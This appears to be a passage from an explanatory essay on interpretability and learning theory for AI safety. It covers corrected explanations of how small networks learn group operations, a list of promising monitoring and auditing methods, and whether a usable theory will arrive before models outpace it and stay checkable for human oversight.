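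Explanations of very small networks have needed correction too. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues explained how small networks learn group operations, a family of tasks that includes modular addition. Dashiell Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. A third team then found both incomplete and offered a broader explanation that included them. Evidence supported each explanation, so a theory that fits every experiment so far may still be incomplete.

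Barez and colleagues list the methods they find promising for six safety tasks, including monitoring models in use and auditing them. Most are probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery, steering, data filtering and behavioural tests. They include scaling-law analysis as a way to shape what a model learns. The list does not include the local learning coefficient, belief states, kernels or renormalisation.

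It is unconfirmed whether any developer relied on a method from physics in a 2026 system card (a public report on a new model), safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) or audit, and the research papers do not settle it. Staff at Anthropic helped to develop the forecasts from the worst queries, which shows that a developer was interested, but not that a forecast affected a release. Finding out would require checking the documents for each release for a decision that would have been different without the method.

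### Will the theory come in time?

Researchers have worked on theories of learning for decades without producing a complete one. Simon and colleagues argue that major sciences usually take decades to develop, that many more people now work on this one, and that large models give theorists new regularities to explain. They list ten open problems that they expect to be solved within the next decade, including how to define a feature and how to predict scaling exponents in advance. If developers release a new generation of models every year, they will release ten generations in that time.

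Barez and colleagues are cautious about spending heavily on a complete understanding of models, because it could delay behavioural safeguards that would help sooner. They say that model capabilities are growing faster than interpretability tools can scale, and that training one such tool on a 9-billion-parameter model can already take thousands of GPU-hours. They suggest that partial understanding combined with strong behavioural safeguards may be enough for many uses.

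Another objection is that AI systems will work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues answer that theory is already useful, that people working with AI are more likely to make the breakthroughs than AI alone, and that human oversight will need a theory people can understand. The first answer is based largely on gains in training efficiency, and the second is a forecast that could soon prove wrong. The third matters most for safety, and it would still apply if AI systems did nearly all the theoretical work.

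People could check much of such a theory without following its derivation. Anyone who can train a network can measure whether the curvature levels off near 2/η. Measurement can test any prediction about events that happen often, but it can't establish that a model will never do something. To accept a claim of that kind, people would have to understand the proof or trust the system that wrote it.
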